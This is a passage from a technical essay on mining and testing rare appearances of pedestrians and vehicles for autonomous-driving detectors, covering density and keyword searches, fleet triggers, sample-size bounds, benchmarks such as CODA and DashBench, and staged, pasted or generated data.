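log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The first term falls as z moves away from the centre of the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x.

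Suppose the embedding is just the vehicle's length, with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. The flow learns z = (x − 5)/2, so dz/dx is 1/2. A car 5 metres long has z = 0 and a rareness of 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61. A lorry 13 metres long has z = 4 and a rareness of 8.92 + 0.69 = 9.61. The difference of 8 means that vehicles are about 3,000 times as dense around 5 metres as around 13. Real embeddings contain many numbers and the flow is nonlinear, so the second term, 0.69 here, also varies from object to object.

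Earlier researchers trained flows directly on images, but those flows responded mostly to local pixel patterns and sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Flows trained on the detector's embeddings work better because the detector has already learned which differences between objects matter.

Jiang and colleagues chose to label whole tracks because this costs less than labelling frame by frame. It also helps with rare appearances, because the detector only has to find an object in one frame for the whole track to be labelled. If it misses a costumed person at 40 metres but finds them at 15, the annotator will also label the earlier frames, which are the most useful for training the detector.

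### Disagreement between five detectors

The second variant replaces the density estimate with a comparison of several networks, like the one for the shape in fog and the person in costume. Jiang and colleagues used five detectors and measured how much their confidence scores for the same object varied:

variance = average of (score − mean score)²

A detector that misses the object gets a score of 0. If the five scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.52 and the variance is 0.18. If all five are 0.9, the variance is 0.

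Disagreement picks out hard objects as well as rare ones, so an object scores 0 unless it passes the filter from the membership test, which requires more than 200 lidar points and a distance under 50 metres.

### Results for large vehicles

Jiang and colleagues tested both variants on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for a random tenth of the training scenes and hid the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those with hidden labels, for humans to label. In the runs below, the detector labelled the other 97%. "Large" means that the box's longest side is over 7 metres, and "regular" means that it is 3 to 7 metres.

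| How the 1,268 tracks were chosen | Large vehicles among them | Average precision, large | Average precision, regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% | 0.355 | 0.881 |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.72% | 0.353 | 0.879 |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.61% | 0.478 | 0.893 |
| Low density | 30.60% | 0.483 | 0.888 |
| Largest boxes drawn by the detector | Not reported | 0.498 | 0.871 |

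The density search found about 388 large vehicles, compared with 33 in the random sample. Searching by disagreement alone found about 174, but average precision on large vehicles was no better than with random picks. Many of those 174 were probably distant or hidden, so labelling them did little to improve the detector. Removing the hard objects raised average precision by 0.125.

Another comparison supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues used the hidden labels to select the tracks on which the detector had done worst, which no real team could do. Average precision on large vehicles was 0.341, slightly below the result for random picks. A team that collects its detector's worst errors may therefore spend most of its budget on objects that more examples can't help the detector find.

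Sorting by box size did slightly better on large vehicles than either variant. If the boxes record the relevant attribute, as they do for the proportions of an overturned lorry, the team should sort by that attribute first. But sorting by size had the worst result in the table for regular vehicles, presumably because it finds only one form of rareness. Density is more useful for finding people in costumes, because boxes don't record what someone is wearing.

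The best results also depended on what labelled the other 97% of the tracks. When a more powerful labelling program replaced the detector, average precision on large vehicles was 0.419 without any search and 0.571 with density and the filter for hard objects combined. A detector trained on fully human-labelled data scored 0.602. Doubling the search budget to 6% of the tracks raised the score to 0.612, so the team matched full labelling with about 16% of the human labels. Tripling the original budget brought no further improvement, with a score of 0.606.

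(The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 30.97% on rare objects. That figure uses a starting value of 0.436 from a chart, whereas the results table gives 0.419 for what appears to be the same detector. With the lower value, the improvement is about 36%.)

Jiang and colleagues also ranked the human-labelled vehicles by rareness, divided them into groups of 2% and measured recall in each group. Recall fell steeply towards the rarest groups for every detector they tested, even the one trained on all the labels. A safety analyst can therefore use the rareness score to find vehicles that a detector is likely to miss, even when nobody has named their form. However, this ranking did not exclude hard objects, so the scarcity of examples may explain only part of the fall.

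### How far the results apply to costumes

Large vehicles are a weak substitute for the forms on the analyst's list. They make up 2.60% of random picks, so they are 2,600 times as common as a form that appears in one track out of 100,000, and many are presumably ordinary buses and lorries. Jiang and colleagues used size because the dataset has no labels for finer forms. The objects that ranked as rarest are more encouraging, as they included flatbed trailers, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, and boxes that annotators had drawn around parts of vehicles, such as a loading ramp.

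Some of the objects ranked rarest were labelling errors. A misplaced box contains an odd mixture of features, so it gets a high score. Finding these errors is useful, but they use up part of the budget. False alarms from the detector are likely to rank high for the same reason, so an annotator first has to check that the object exists.

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports that detectors have trouble distinguishing fine-grained classes when they have only sparse lidar shapes, and that adding camera images helps. The detector that Jiang and colleagues used works on lidar, so their search may not rank a person in a gorilla suit as rare, because the person may look much like someone in a thick coat. The lidar detector would then probably find the person without difficulty, while a camera detector in the same car might not. A team therefore needs to run the search on the features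 of each detector whose failures it wants to find.

The most serious limit is that an object without a box has no embedding and so gets no score. In annotated recordings, the team can use the human-drawn box instead. Missing a costumed person in every frame is the detector's worst failure, but in unlabelled recordings that person never appears in the ranking. Finding such people requires a search that starts from the images rather than from detected boxes.

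### Rare words

*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for rare examples developed at the robotaxi company Cruise. A vision-language model describes the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that look uncommon in each camera image. A language model reduces the description to keywords and drops those that don't concern road users. The program counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole collection and ranks each frame by its rarest keyword. This works better than using the average because most objects in a street are ordinary, so the many cars in a frame would outweigh a single "dinosaur costume".

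Ye and colleagues counted keywords in the recordings instead of using the simpler method of asking the model which images are rare, because its answers would depend on what is rare in its own training data. The model might label a decorated lorry as rare even if such lorries are common in one country's recordings. Counting keywords in those recordings corrects for this.

They repeated the 10% and 3% set-up with a different detector, using disagreement between five networks as the baseline. Although they call this baseline by the name that Jiang and colleagues gave to the density variant, the experiment probably doesn't compare keywords with density. They also combined the two rankings by choosing frames for which no other frame scored at least as high on both and higher on one.

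| Objects | Disagreement | Keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, 8 metres or longer | 0.271 | 0.380 | 0.393 |
| Vehicles, 10 metres or longer | 0.167 | 0.252 | 0.251 |
| Pedestrians, 1.4 metres or shorter | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.216 |
| Pedestrians, 1.2 metres or shorter | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| All pedestrians | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.654 |

The numbers are average precision after retraining. Keywords helped most with long vehicles and had mixed results for short pedestrians, most of whom are probably children. Combining keywords with disagreement did best in three of the four rare groups. This is because, in the examples, selecting by disagreement tended to find large vehicles, while keywords also found vehicles of ordinary size but unusual form, such as a small dump truck and a detached trailer.

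The descriptions contained errors. In one image the model described a yellow wall as a yellow truck, and in another it described a badly parked van but omitted the fire engine. Some errors did no harm, because an object that is hard to describe often gets a strange description, which also ranks as rare. A more worrying error for costumes would be to describe a person in a bear suit as "man in brown coat", because the frame would then rank as ordinary. Ye and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer of these errors.

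*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar score to choose 1,000 unusual scenes for a benchmark. It counts how often scene elements appear in existing text annotations and scores each one's rarity by inverse document frequency, usually log(number of annotations / number that contain the element). An element in 10 of a million annotations scores 11.5, and one in half of them scores 0.7. People then checked the highest-ranked scenes.

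### Searching with text or example images

An analyst who already has "person on crutches" on the list wants more images of people on crutches, whereas searches by density or keyword return anything unusual. Some vision-language models make a specific search possible because they embed text and images in the same space, where an image's embedding lies close to that of a matching description. A search program computes the embedding of every image in advance. The analyst then types a description or supplies a few example images, and the program ranks the archive by the angle between each image's embedding and the query's.

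*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, had annotators look through 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. The annotation took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total. Because people had inspected every image, the team knew how many examples each search had missed.

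They scored each ranking by average precision, calculated here as the mean of the precision at each correct image in the list. If the only two correct images are in places 1 and 10, the score is (1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 60%. If they are in places 100 and 200, the score is 1%.

Averaged over all 90 kinds, the best text search scored 14.27% and the best search by example image scored 8.31%. Many of the kinds, such as cows and hydrants, are novel classes for a typical detector. The table shows some that are closer to rare appearances of known classes, with fog for comparison. Each number in the table is the best result from any of the eight methods tested.

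| Kind | Text search | Search with five example images |
|---|---|---|
| Person with sticks or crutches | 16.56% | 0.96% |
| Wheelchair | 5.65% | 8.67% |
| Person on a loading area | 2.51% | 2.11% |
| Vehicle with an open door | 7.58% | 2.96% |
| Vehicle with a bicycle on the roof | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| Temporarily invalidated sign | 0.15% | 0.84% |
| Fog | 87.33% | 77.07% |

Fog is easy to find because it changes the whole image. Crutches and covered signs take up only a few pixels, so they barely affect an embedding of the whole image. Smaller objects are generally much harder to find. With one of the models, text search scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. The best text method overall compares the query with thousands of small patches of each image, which probably explains much of its advantage.

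Results also depend on the model. For crutches, the second-best text method scored only 5.56%. An analyst can't know beforehand which model suits a given kind, so it makes sense to run several and check the first results from each.

The searches also return things that are only related to the query. Queries for cows returned road signs with a picture of a cow, and queries for medical staff returned ambulances. A query for "person carrying a bicycle" might similarly return cyclists, parked bicycles and cars with a bicycle rack. A wrong result does little harm if an annotator can reject it in a second or two, but it still uses some of the budget.

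The method may be more useful in practice than these scores suggest. Average precision falls when a search ranks correct examples low, but an analyst who needs 40 examples only has to look at the top of the list. Of the first 50 results for open car boots, 44 were correct, although the best average precision for that kind was only 7.58%. But open boots were the most successful of the six queries for which Embacher and colleagues published such counts. For bicycles on roofs, even the top results are likely to be mostly wrong.

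Teams can improve the results in several ways:

- Choose the example images carefully. Five varied and clearly visible examples scored 7.95%, compared with an average of 5.36% for five random ones.
- Search parts of images. A program first proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, and the search then compares each region with the query. This raised the score for example images from 7.95% to 12.46%. It may also find people whom the car's own detector missed, because the proposals don't depend on that detector.
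- Train the search model on driving images. This raised its text score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

Faster searches let an analyst try more queries. One query over the test images took 0.28 seconds with a search index, but over 20 hours with a detector that looks for the described object in every image. The detector is slower because it can't finish processing an image until it has the query text.

Other systems search for events. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, collected 10,000 plain-language queries about interactions between road users in 1,000 recorded drives, and found that vision-language models did poorly without further adaptation. Some later systems turn the query into a short program that checks the positions and speeds of tracks, which suits queries such as "pedestrian crossing in front of a turning bus". *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026)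 notes that tracks from a detector contain gaps and missing objects, and that hand-written functions are hard to extend to arbitrary visual concepts. The AutoMine system therefore adds functions that call a vision-language model. Tracks are again the weak point when searching for people in costumes, because a person the detector misses has no track.

### Triggers that run in the fleet

All these methods search data that the company has already stored. A large fleet records far more than it can upload, so each car has to select which recordings to keep. A trigger is a rule that runs in the car and saves a few seconds of sensor data when a condition is met. Embacher and colleagues consider large-scale data collection from customers' cars infeasible without filters that can recognise the desired objects.

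Useful conditions for rare appearances include:

- the label of one track changes several times, as it did in Tempe
- lidar or radar measures a solid object in the lane, but the camera detector has no box there
- a track appears for the first time at close range, although nothing blocked the view before
- the driver brakes or takes over while the software sees no reason to slow down
- the embedding of an object is close to a query that the company has sent to the cars

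The first four conditions don't require anyone to name the form in advance, but they depend on a visible conflict. If a detector consistently reports a costumed person as a roadside bush, none of these conditions would be triggered unless the driver reacted, and a robotaxi has no driver. The embedding condition works without a conflict, but the analyst has to know what to look for.

Even a good trigger saves mostly ordinary objects. For example, a fleet might meet 10 million pedestrians a day, 100 of them in full-body costumes. If the trigger fires for 20 of those 100 and for one in 1,000 of the others, the company receives 20 useful clips and about 10,000 useless ones each day. About one clip in 500 then shows a costume, which is 200 times the share of costumes among all the pedestrians the fleet meets. A text search could then rank the clips so that annotators see the most likely ones first.

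There seems to be little published evidence on how many rare appearances such triggers catch, so the team should measure this itself. It could have a few cars save short clips at random times, have annotators find the clips that show listed kinds, and count how many of those would have fired the trigger. For very rare kinds, the team would have to stage the encounters.

Triggers also work only from the day the company installs them. If the analyst adds foil blankets to the list in June, she can run a text search for them in recordings of the April marathon, but a new trigger can't capture any until the next race.

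### A search budget

How much a search helps depends on how rare the target is. Suppose that one pedestrian track in 100,000 shows a person in a costume, and that annotators can check 1,000 tracks. A search that enriches the picks a hundredfold raises the share of costumes among them to one in 1,000. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Random picks | Enriched picks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finds among 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
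| Chance of at least one find | 1% | 63% |
| Picks needed for a 95% chance of one find | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Picks needed for 100 finds on average | 10 million | 100,000 |

At half a minute per track, 1,000 checks take a little over eight hours. In that day, annotators would almost certainly find no costumes with random picks, and would still find none 37% of the time with enriched picks, so one unsuccessful day does not show that the archive contains no costumes. Finding 100 would take about 830 hours with enrichment and over 80,000 without.

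A hundredfold enrichment is an assumption, and the published results don't show whether it is realistic. The density search enriched large vehicles about twelvefold. At that rate, 1,000 picks would contain an average of 0.12 costumes. But large vehicles made up 2.60% of the tracks, so no search could have enriched them more than 38-fold. The limit is higher for rarer objects. The team can also improve the search, for example by using the first costume it finds as an example image for the next query.

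The archive also has to contain enough examples. The invented training set of 200,000 pedestrian tracks would hold only about two people in costumes. To find 100, the team needs an archive of at least 10 million pedestrian tracks, or 20 million if the search shows annotators only half of the costumed people. A company with a smaller archive will have to stage the recordings or install a trigger to capture new examples at Halloween.

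## Testing a detector on rare appearances

A hundred recordings of people in costumes are of little use if the team simply adds them to its general test set, because they barely affect overall recall. If rare appearances make up 0.1% of all objects, missing every one lowers overall recall by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, which is about 0.2 percentage points for a test set of 10,000 objects and a recall of 96%. If a new version found 96.2% of common forms but no rare appearances, its overall recall would still rise to 96.1%, and the team would probably release it as an improvement.

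The team therefore needs a separate test set, and a separate score, for each kind on its list.

### A test set for each kind

Before training, the team should split its recordings into training and test sets by physical object, not by frame. If some frames of a track go into training and the rest into the test set, the detector may do well because it was trained on other frames of the same person. The same applies to a costume that two volunteers wore in turn, or a marathon runner whom three of the company's cars recorded on the same morning. Searching for test objects whose embeddings are very close to a training object's will catch some of these duplicates.

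The result also depends on how the team found its examples. A test set built with the density search of Jiang and colleagues leaves out people the detector never boxed, so it overstates recall. A set of known misses understates recall. Staged recordings and text searches of whole images have neither bias, but text searches favour large, clearly visible objects. It helps to record the origin of every example and score each origin separately.

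Each set also needs a control group of ordinary pedestrians at similar distances and in similar light, preferably from the same recordings. If the detector misses 15% of costumed people and 14% of the control group, the costumes cause few of the misses.

For a car, finding the person in some frame or other is not enough. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. A sensible rule for a city robotaxi might count a track as a success only if the detector reports a pedestrian by the time the car is 25 metres away. Here is an invented report that separates three ways of succeeding:

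| Kind | Tracks | Any box by 25 m | Labelled "pedestrian" by 25 m | Label stays the same afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians (control) | 300 | 298 | 296 | 290 |
| Full-body costume | 60 | 55 | 41 | 36 |
| Pushing a bicycle | 120 | 119 | 97 | 64 |
| Lying on the road | 40 | 22 | 20 | 19 |

The detector nearly always finds people pushing bicycles, but it often switches between classes for the same person, which is the fault that mattered in the Tempe crash. A better tracker might help with this without new recordings. It wouldn't help with people lying on the road, because the detector misses about half of them.

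The report uses recall rather than average precision because average precision depends on false alarms, which can't be assigned to a kind of appearance. A detector reports "pedestrian", never "pedestrian in costume". The team can count false alarms only for the class as a whole, and should do so at the same confidence threshold used for recall. Without that count, a detector could get perfect recall on costumes by reporting pedestrians everywhere, and the test wouldn't show the problem.

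After a bad result, the team will collect more examples of costumes, retrain the detector and test it again. If it tests ten versions on the same 60 costumes, it will end up choosing one that happens to suit those 60. The team should therefore keep part of each test set unused until the final test.

### How many examples are enough

The calculation that gave the limit on lying people in the training set also gives a limit on the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses none of n independent examples of a rare appearance, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of all such cases. That limit is about 1% with 300 examples and 10% with 30.

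Misses raise the requirement:

| Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Examples needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 |

The team has to fix n before testing. If it keeps adding examples until the bound looks acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds. That confidence also applies to only one kind at a time. With 20 kinds, each bound has its own 5% chance of being too low, so the team has to replace 3/n with 6/n to be 95% confident in all 20 together. A bound of 1% then requires 600 examples of each kind without a failure, or 12,000 altogether.

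The bound on the miss rate need not be 1% for every kind, because kinds differ in how often they appear and how dangerous a miss is. In the invented ranking of kinds, a robotaxi encounters 20 people pushing bicycles and 0.5 people lying on the road per million kilometres. At a miss rate of 10%, it would miss two people with bicycles per million kilometres but only one person lying down per 20 million. To miss people with bicycles equally rarely, it would need a miss rate of 0.25%, which takes 1,200 examples without a miss to demonstrate. However, a miss is much more likely to kill someone lying down, which is a reason to set a stricter bound for that kind.

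All of this requires independent examples, and 300 frames of one costumed person are nowhere near 300 examples. If the detector fails to recognise the costume in one frame, it will probably fail in the next, a tenth of a second later. Statisticians correct for this with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between results in frames of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.9, 300 frames of one person are worth 1.1 examples. Twenty frames each of 15 people are worth about 17.

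Published tests of rare situations sometimes have very few independent cases. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) tests a planner on three-point turns with 25 frames, all from one scene, and on setting off after a full stop with 40 frames from eight scenes. The 25 frames can show how the planner behaves during one three-point turn, but not how often it fails at such turns.

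People with the same appearance may need to be counted as one example. Suppose that 60 volunteers take turns wearing five costumes and the detector finds all 60. If the costume decides the outcome, the team has only five examples. The approximation 3/n is poor for such small numbers, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of costumes that the detector misses. With 60 different costumes, all detected, the bound would have been 5%. Adding costumes is therefore more useful than filming the same five for longer.

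The calculation is also valid only if the examples are a fair sample of what the car will meet. Three hundred costumes filmed in the same sunny car park would be enough for the formula, but the bound would apply only to costumes in that car park.

### Common and novel classes in CODA

The CODA dataset is an early attempt to test detectors only on unusual objects. Li and colleagues assembled 1,500 scenes containing 5,937 objects of 34 classes. They took 309 scenes from KITTI, 134 from nuScenes and 1,057 from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. Each object had to be blocking, or about to block, a possible path of the car, and had to belong to a novel class or be a "novel instance" of a common one.

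Nobody could look through a million scenes, so a program narrowed down ONCE first:

1. It removed the lidar points on the ground and grouped the rest into clusters, each a possible obstacle.
2. It projected the clusters onto the camera image as boxes and dropped those that were tiny or far away.
3. It dropped boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings and trees, according to a network that labels pixels.
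4. It dropped boxes that matched a common object found by an existing detector.

About 10% of the scenes remained, and annotators chose the final 1,057 from these. For KITTI and nuScenes, people used the existing annotations of uncommon objects to select scenes. Two other annotators checked each annotator's work.

Li and colleagues then measured average recall, the mean recall at ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. It is lower than ordinary recall because a loosely drawn box counts at 50% but not at 95%. The table shows four of their results. SODA10M and BDD100K are large driving datasets. The first column of scores is for test or validation images from the dataset the detector was trained on.

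| Detector | Trained on | Own dataset | All of CODA | Common classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Deformable DETR | SODA10M | 49.4% | 7.2% | 34.6% | Cannot report them |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9% | 6.8% | 23.9% | Cannot report them |
| ORE (open-world) | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The 12.8% was the best result of any detector on the whole of CODA, but it is a poor measure of how detectors handle rare appearances because more than 90% of the objects belong to novel classes. ORE, which extends Faster R-CNN to mark objects as unknown, found only 7.6% of the novel objects, even when a 50% overlap between boxes counted as a match. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues used the whole of CODA, along with other data, to fit the part of ORE that separates known objects from unknown ones. ORE was therefore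 tested on data used to fit it, and it would presumably have done no better without that help.

The column for common classes is closer to the analyst's question. It covers pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles, and the selection rule should have admitted only unusual instances of them. The detectors found between 33% and 63% of these objects at an overlap of 50%. But the published results are divided only by class, so they don't separate rare appearances from ordinary objects that were hard to detect. An object of a common class could pass the program's last filter simply because the existing detector had missed it, and Li and colleagues describe these objects as "hard cases". Some may be strange-looking cyclists, while others may be ordinary pedestrians behind a van. The annotators' check for novelty should have removed many of the ordinary objects.

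CODA's selection of objects also makes recall look worse than it would on a fair sample, because one network's misses helped to select the objects and networks tend to make similar errors. The dataset has fewer than 600 objects of common classes, so few kinds could have reached 300 examples even if someone had tagged them. A team could still reuse CODA by recording the form, distance and visibility of each of those objects.

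Li and colleagues also tried adapting two detectors with a single example of each of the 34 classes. Average recall was 4.9% for one and 6.7% for the other. All the detectors in the experiment date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a weak guide to how well current detectors would do.

### Recent benchmarks of events and planning

More recent benchmarks test much stronger models, but mostly on what happens in a scene and what the car should do about it.

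In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) present DashBench, a collection of 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. They tested 25 video language models, which take a clip and answer questions about it in words. They showed each model 16 frames and gave it several prompts, one of which was simply to say what was unusual. Another language model judged whether each answer described the same event as a human-checked description.

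GPT-5 had the best average, at 34.75%, but its score ranged from 19.95% to 46.52% depending on the wording of the prompt. The best open-source model averaged 20.67%, and models fine-tuned on driving data scored 10.01% at most. GPT-5 also recognised that something unusual or dangerous was happening in 97.83% of the clips, but every clip contains such an event, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

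Nearly all the categories are events, such as a car hitting a kerb or overtaking dangerously. The closest to rare appearances are people and vehicles that have fallen over: three clips of pedestrians, six of cyclists and 45 of motorbikes, or 3% of the total. Manalu and colleagues give results by category for one small model, Qwen3-VL 8B. It gave five answers for each of the three clips of fallen pedestrians, and 7 of the 15 (46.67%) were right. A wrong answer doesn't mean that the model missed the person, because the judge also required the right cause and timing.

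Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested planners rather than detectors in *ExceptionDrive*. They edited hazards into real nuScenes images, producing 3,181 pairs of original and altered scenes, and checked whether the planned path entered the hazard's area. The 21 tasks fall into six groups, including sudden emergence, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. All seven planners planned a path into the hazard's area in at least 78.11% of the edited scenes, and the highest rate was 92.13%.

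A planner may enter the area because it failed to detect the hazard or because it detected the hazard but planned badly, and the unsafe rate does not distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues group cases by location and suitable response because the right response to the same vehicle may be to stop in one place and drive around it in another. This grouping makes sense for a planner, but it means that no score isolates vehicles or people of unusual form.

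KITScenes LongTail consists of 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-west Germany. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) selected them for road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and fast overtaking, and included some ordinary intersections. They score a planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert, with 4 for a safe path that ignores the instruction, such as going straight on instead of turning right. Alpamayo 2, a model built for driving, did best with an average of 5.06. Among general-purpose models, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05.

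None of these scores is specifically for rare appearances, although an accident scene may well contain an overturned car. The tests also compared the actions each model described with the path it planned. In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one described action didn't match the path. In one example, a model reported that part of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, but then planned to continue straight ahead. For eight of the ten models, the described actions were usually better than the planned ones. So even if a model correctly describes a person in a bear costume, the team still has to check where the car would go.

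Wagner and colleagues argue that long-tail decisions, "not perception", have long been the bottleneck in automated driving. This is a good reason to test decisions too, but a weak reason to skip testing the detector. They point to robotaxis that already operate in varied places and to earlier work on perception, but they did not measure how well any detector finds unusual forms of known classes. As the arithmetic above shows, perception can also improve overall while failing completely on 0.1% of objects.

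The way researchers select clips can also hide detection failures. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a rare object doesn't qualify a clip unless the recording car reacts to it, for instance by braking. If the car fails to detect a costumed pedestrian, it doesn't brake. Unless the two come dangerously close, the clip will get a low score, and the collection will lack the case the analyst most wants to see. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which covers Waymo's long-tail dataset, sorts drives into 11 categories, including cyclists, special vehicles and debris. The "special vehicles" category probably includes some rare appearances, but "pedestrians" covers interactions with pedestrians of any form.

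For the detector itself, these benchmarks are no substitute for test sets that the team builds from its own list.

### Staged, pasted and simulated examples

The archive will contain too few examples of many rare appearances, so the team has to make some. The main methods differ in how much of each new example is real.

| Method | What is real | What may differ from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | Object, street and sensor data | Behaviour, and the variety of people and places |
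| Object pasted into a recording | Street, and perhaps a photograph of the object | Edges, shadows, scale and lidar data |
| Simulator | Nothing, but every position is known exactly | Surfaces, light and sensor noise |
| Generative world model | Nothing, but the model learned from real recordings | Details and physics of unfamiliar objects |

Staging gives the most reliable sensor data, because a real camera and lidar record a real person. But the staged recordings may not represent ordinary traffic. Volunteers walk more carefully than drunk people going home from a carnival, and the team may film everyone at the same site. The team can check for this by comparing the detector's miss rates in staged and ordinary recordings of a kind of appearance that is easy to find in the archive, such as people under umbrellas. Some appearances need a dummy, since nobody should lie down in front of a moving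 test car. A foam dummy may look right to the camera but reflect radar differently from a person, so a test of the whole car needs a dummy that is realistic for all its sensors.

Pasting objects into existing images is cheaper. Li and colleagues mention Fishyscapes, a dataset that overlays pictures of objects from the web on street scenes. But the detector may respond to the editing, since a sharp edge or a missing shadow can make an object easier or harder to find than it would be on the road. Pasting also leaves the lidar scan unchanged, so the team has to add points for the new object and remove those it would hide.

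Modern editing programs avoid the crudest of these errors. Luo and colleagues had people inspect 168 of the edits that their automatic reviewer had approved, and five failed. The 95% upper bound on the share of faulty edits is therefore about 6%, or roughly 200 of the 3,181. This is good evidence that the pictures look plausible, but testing whether a planner responds to an edited hazard as it would to a real one requires real hazards for comparison.

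Their paired design suits costumes well. The team could make two copies of each of 200 street images, then insert an ordinary pedestrian in one copy and a costumed pedestrian of the same size in the same place in the other. Suppose the detector finds both people in 170 pairs, only the ordinary one in 24, only the costumed one in 2 and neither in 4. If the costume made no difference, the 26 pairs in which the detector found only one person would split about evenly. Both copies contain similar editing errors, so most of the difference must come from the costume.

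Simulators offer complete control over position, light and weather, but they are weakest at reproducing appearance, which matters most for these tests. Wagner and colleagues say that sensor data from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, differ greatly from real data, and that more realistic methods based on neural networks are expensive and prone to visual errors. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) started with about 80 types of scenario and discarded those that were difficult to build, especially cases that depend on appearance, such as potholes and small debris. It kept more than 50, all about how road users interact.

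Networks don't always do worse on artificial images. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested did at least as well on rendered objects in ordinary poses as on real photographs, although each rendering showed only a single object on a plain background.

### Generative world models

A generative world model is a network that produces video of a scene and continues it in response to actions, such as the car's steering. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one that adapts Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, to driving. Waymo says it can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. But an elephant is a novel class for most detectors and a tornado is weather, so an analyst can't judge from these examples how accurately the model would draw a lorry lying on its side.

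A realistic picture is in any case not the same as a realistic test. The team can check a generator on kinds for which it already has real examples, by generating matching scenes and comparing how often the detector fails. In this invented comparison, each percentage is the share of people whom the detector missed:

| | Real recordings | Generated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians | 4% | 9% |
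| People on crutches | 12% | 18% |
| People pushing bicycles | 20% | 10% |

The detector misses more ordinary people in the generated scenes than in real recordings, so something about the rendering causes extra misses. Compared with ordinary people in the same kind of scene, crutches raise the miss rate by 8 percentage points in real recordings and 9 in generated ones. Bicycles raise it by 16 points in real recordings but only 1 in generated ones, perhaps because the generator separates the person from the bicycle too clearly. The generator closely matched the real recordings for crutches but not for bicycles, so the team has little reason to trust it on costumes.

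Until a generator has passed such a check on many kinds of rare appearance, its results are useful mainly for finding possible failures. If the detector misses a generated person in a lobster costume, the team can hire the costume and test whether the detector also misses a real person wearing it. Until then, successful detections of generated people shouldn't count towards the 300.

A more basic worry is that a generator also needs training data. If it learned only from the company's recordings, which contain two people in costumes among 200,000 pedestrian tracks, it has hardly more information about costumes than the detector has. Asked for a person in a bear costume, it may reproduce one of the two or draw a man in a brown coat. Training the detector on ten thousand such pictures, all labelled as costumes, would make the training data appear to cover costumes when it doesn't.

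Waymo says that most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, while Genie 3 first learned from a huge and varied collection of videos (The Decoder, *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*). This is a convincing argument for using Genie 3 to simulate things that are rare on the road but common on video, such as costumes. It is less convincing for things that people seldom film from the front of a car, such as the roof of an overturned lorry at road level.

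Generated data is also less convincing for lidar. The Decoder reports that further training translates what Genie 3 learned from video into lidar data for Waymo's own sensors. That step presumably relies on Waymo's recordings, because ordinary videos don't contain lidar measurements. The model may therefore generate realistic video of an inflatable dinosaur but have had little or no data on how its thin, shiny plastic reflects a laser. The generated lidar data could then be wrong even if the video looked perfect, and a detector trained on it would learn the wrong shape. Scanning a few real inflatable costumes and comparing the points with the generated ones would reveal the error in an afternoon.

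An automatic reviewer may also miss such errors. Luo and colleagues used a vision-language model to approve edits, which works as long as the model has learned what the object should look like. If the generator and the reviewer were trained on similar videos, both may get the object's appearance wrong in the same way. People should inspect a larger share of the pictures for kinds that are rare everywhere.

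Even a generator with gaps can help by combining things it can already draw. It might place a familiar costume in the rain, at night or behind a pushchair, and so supply some of the combinations that pairwise testing requires. But the team has to count how much variety the pictures contain. A thousand generated pictures with only 12 distinct costumes amount to 12 examples of costumes. Even if the detector found all 12 on a real road, the upper bound on the share of costumes it misses would still be 22%.

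## Estimating what the list has missed

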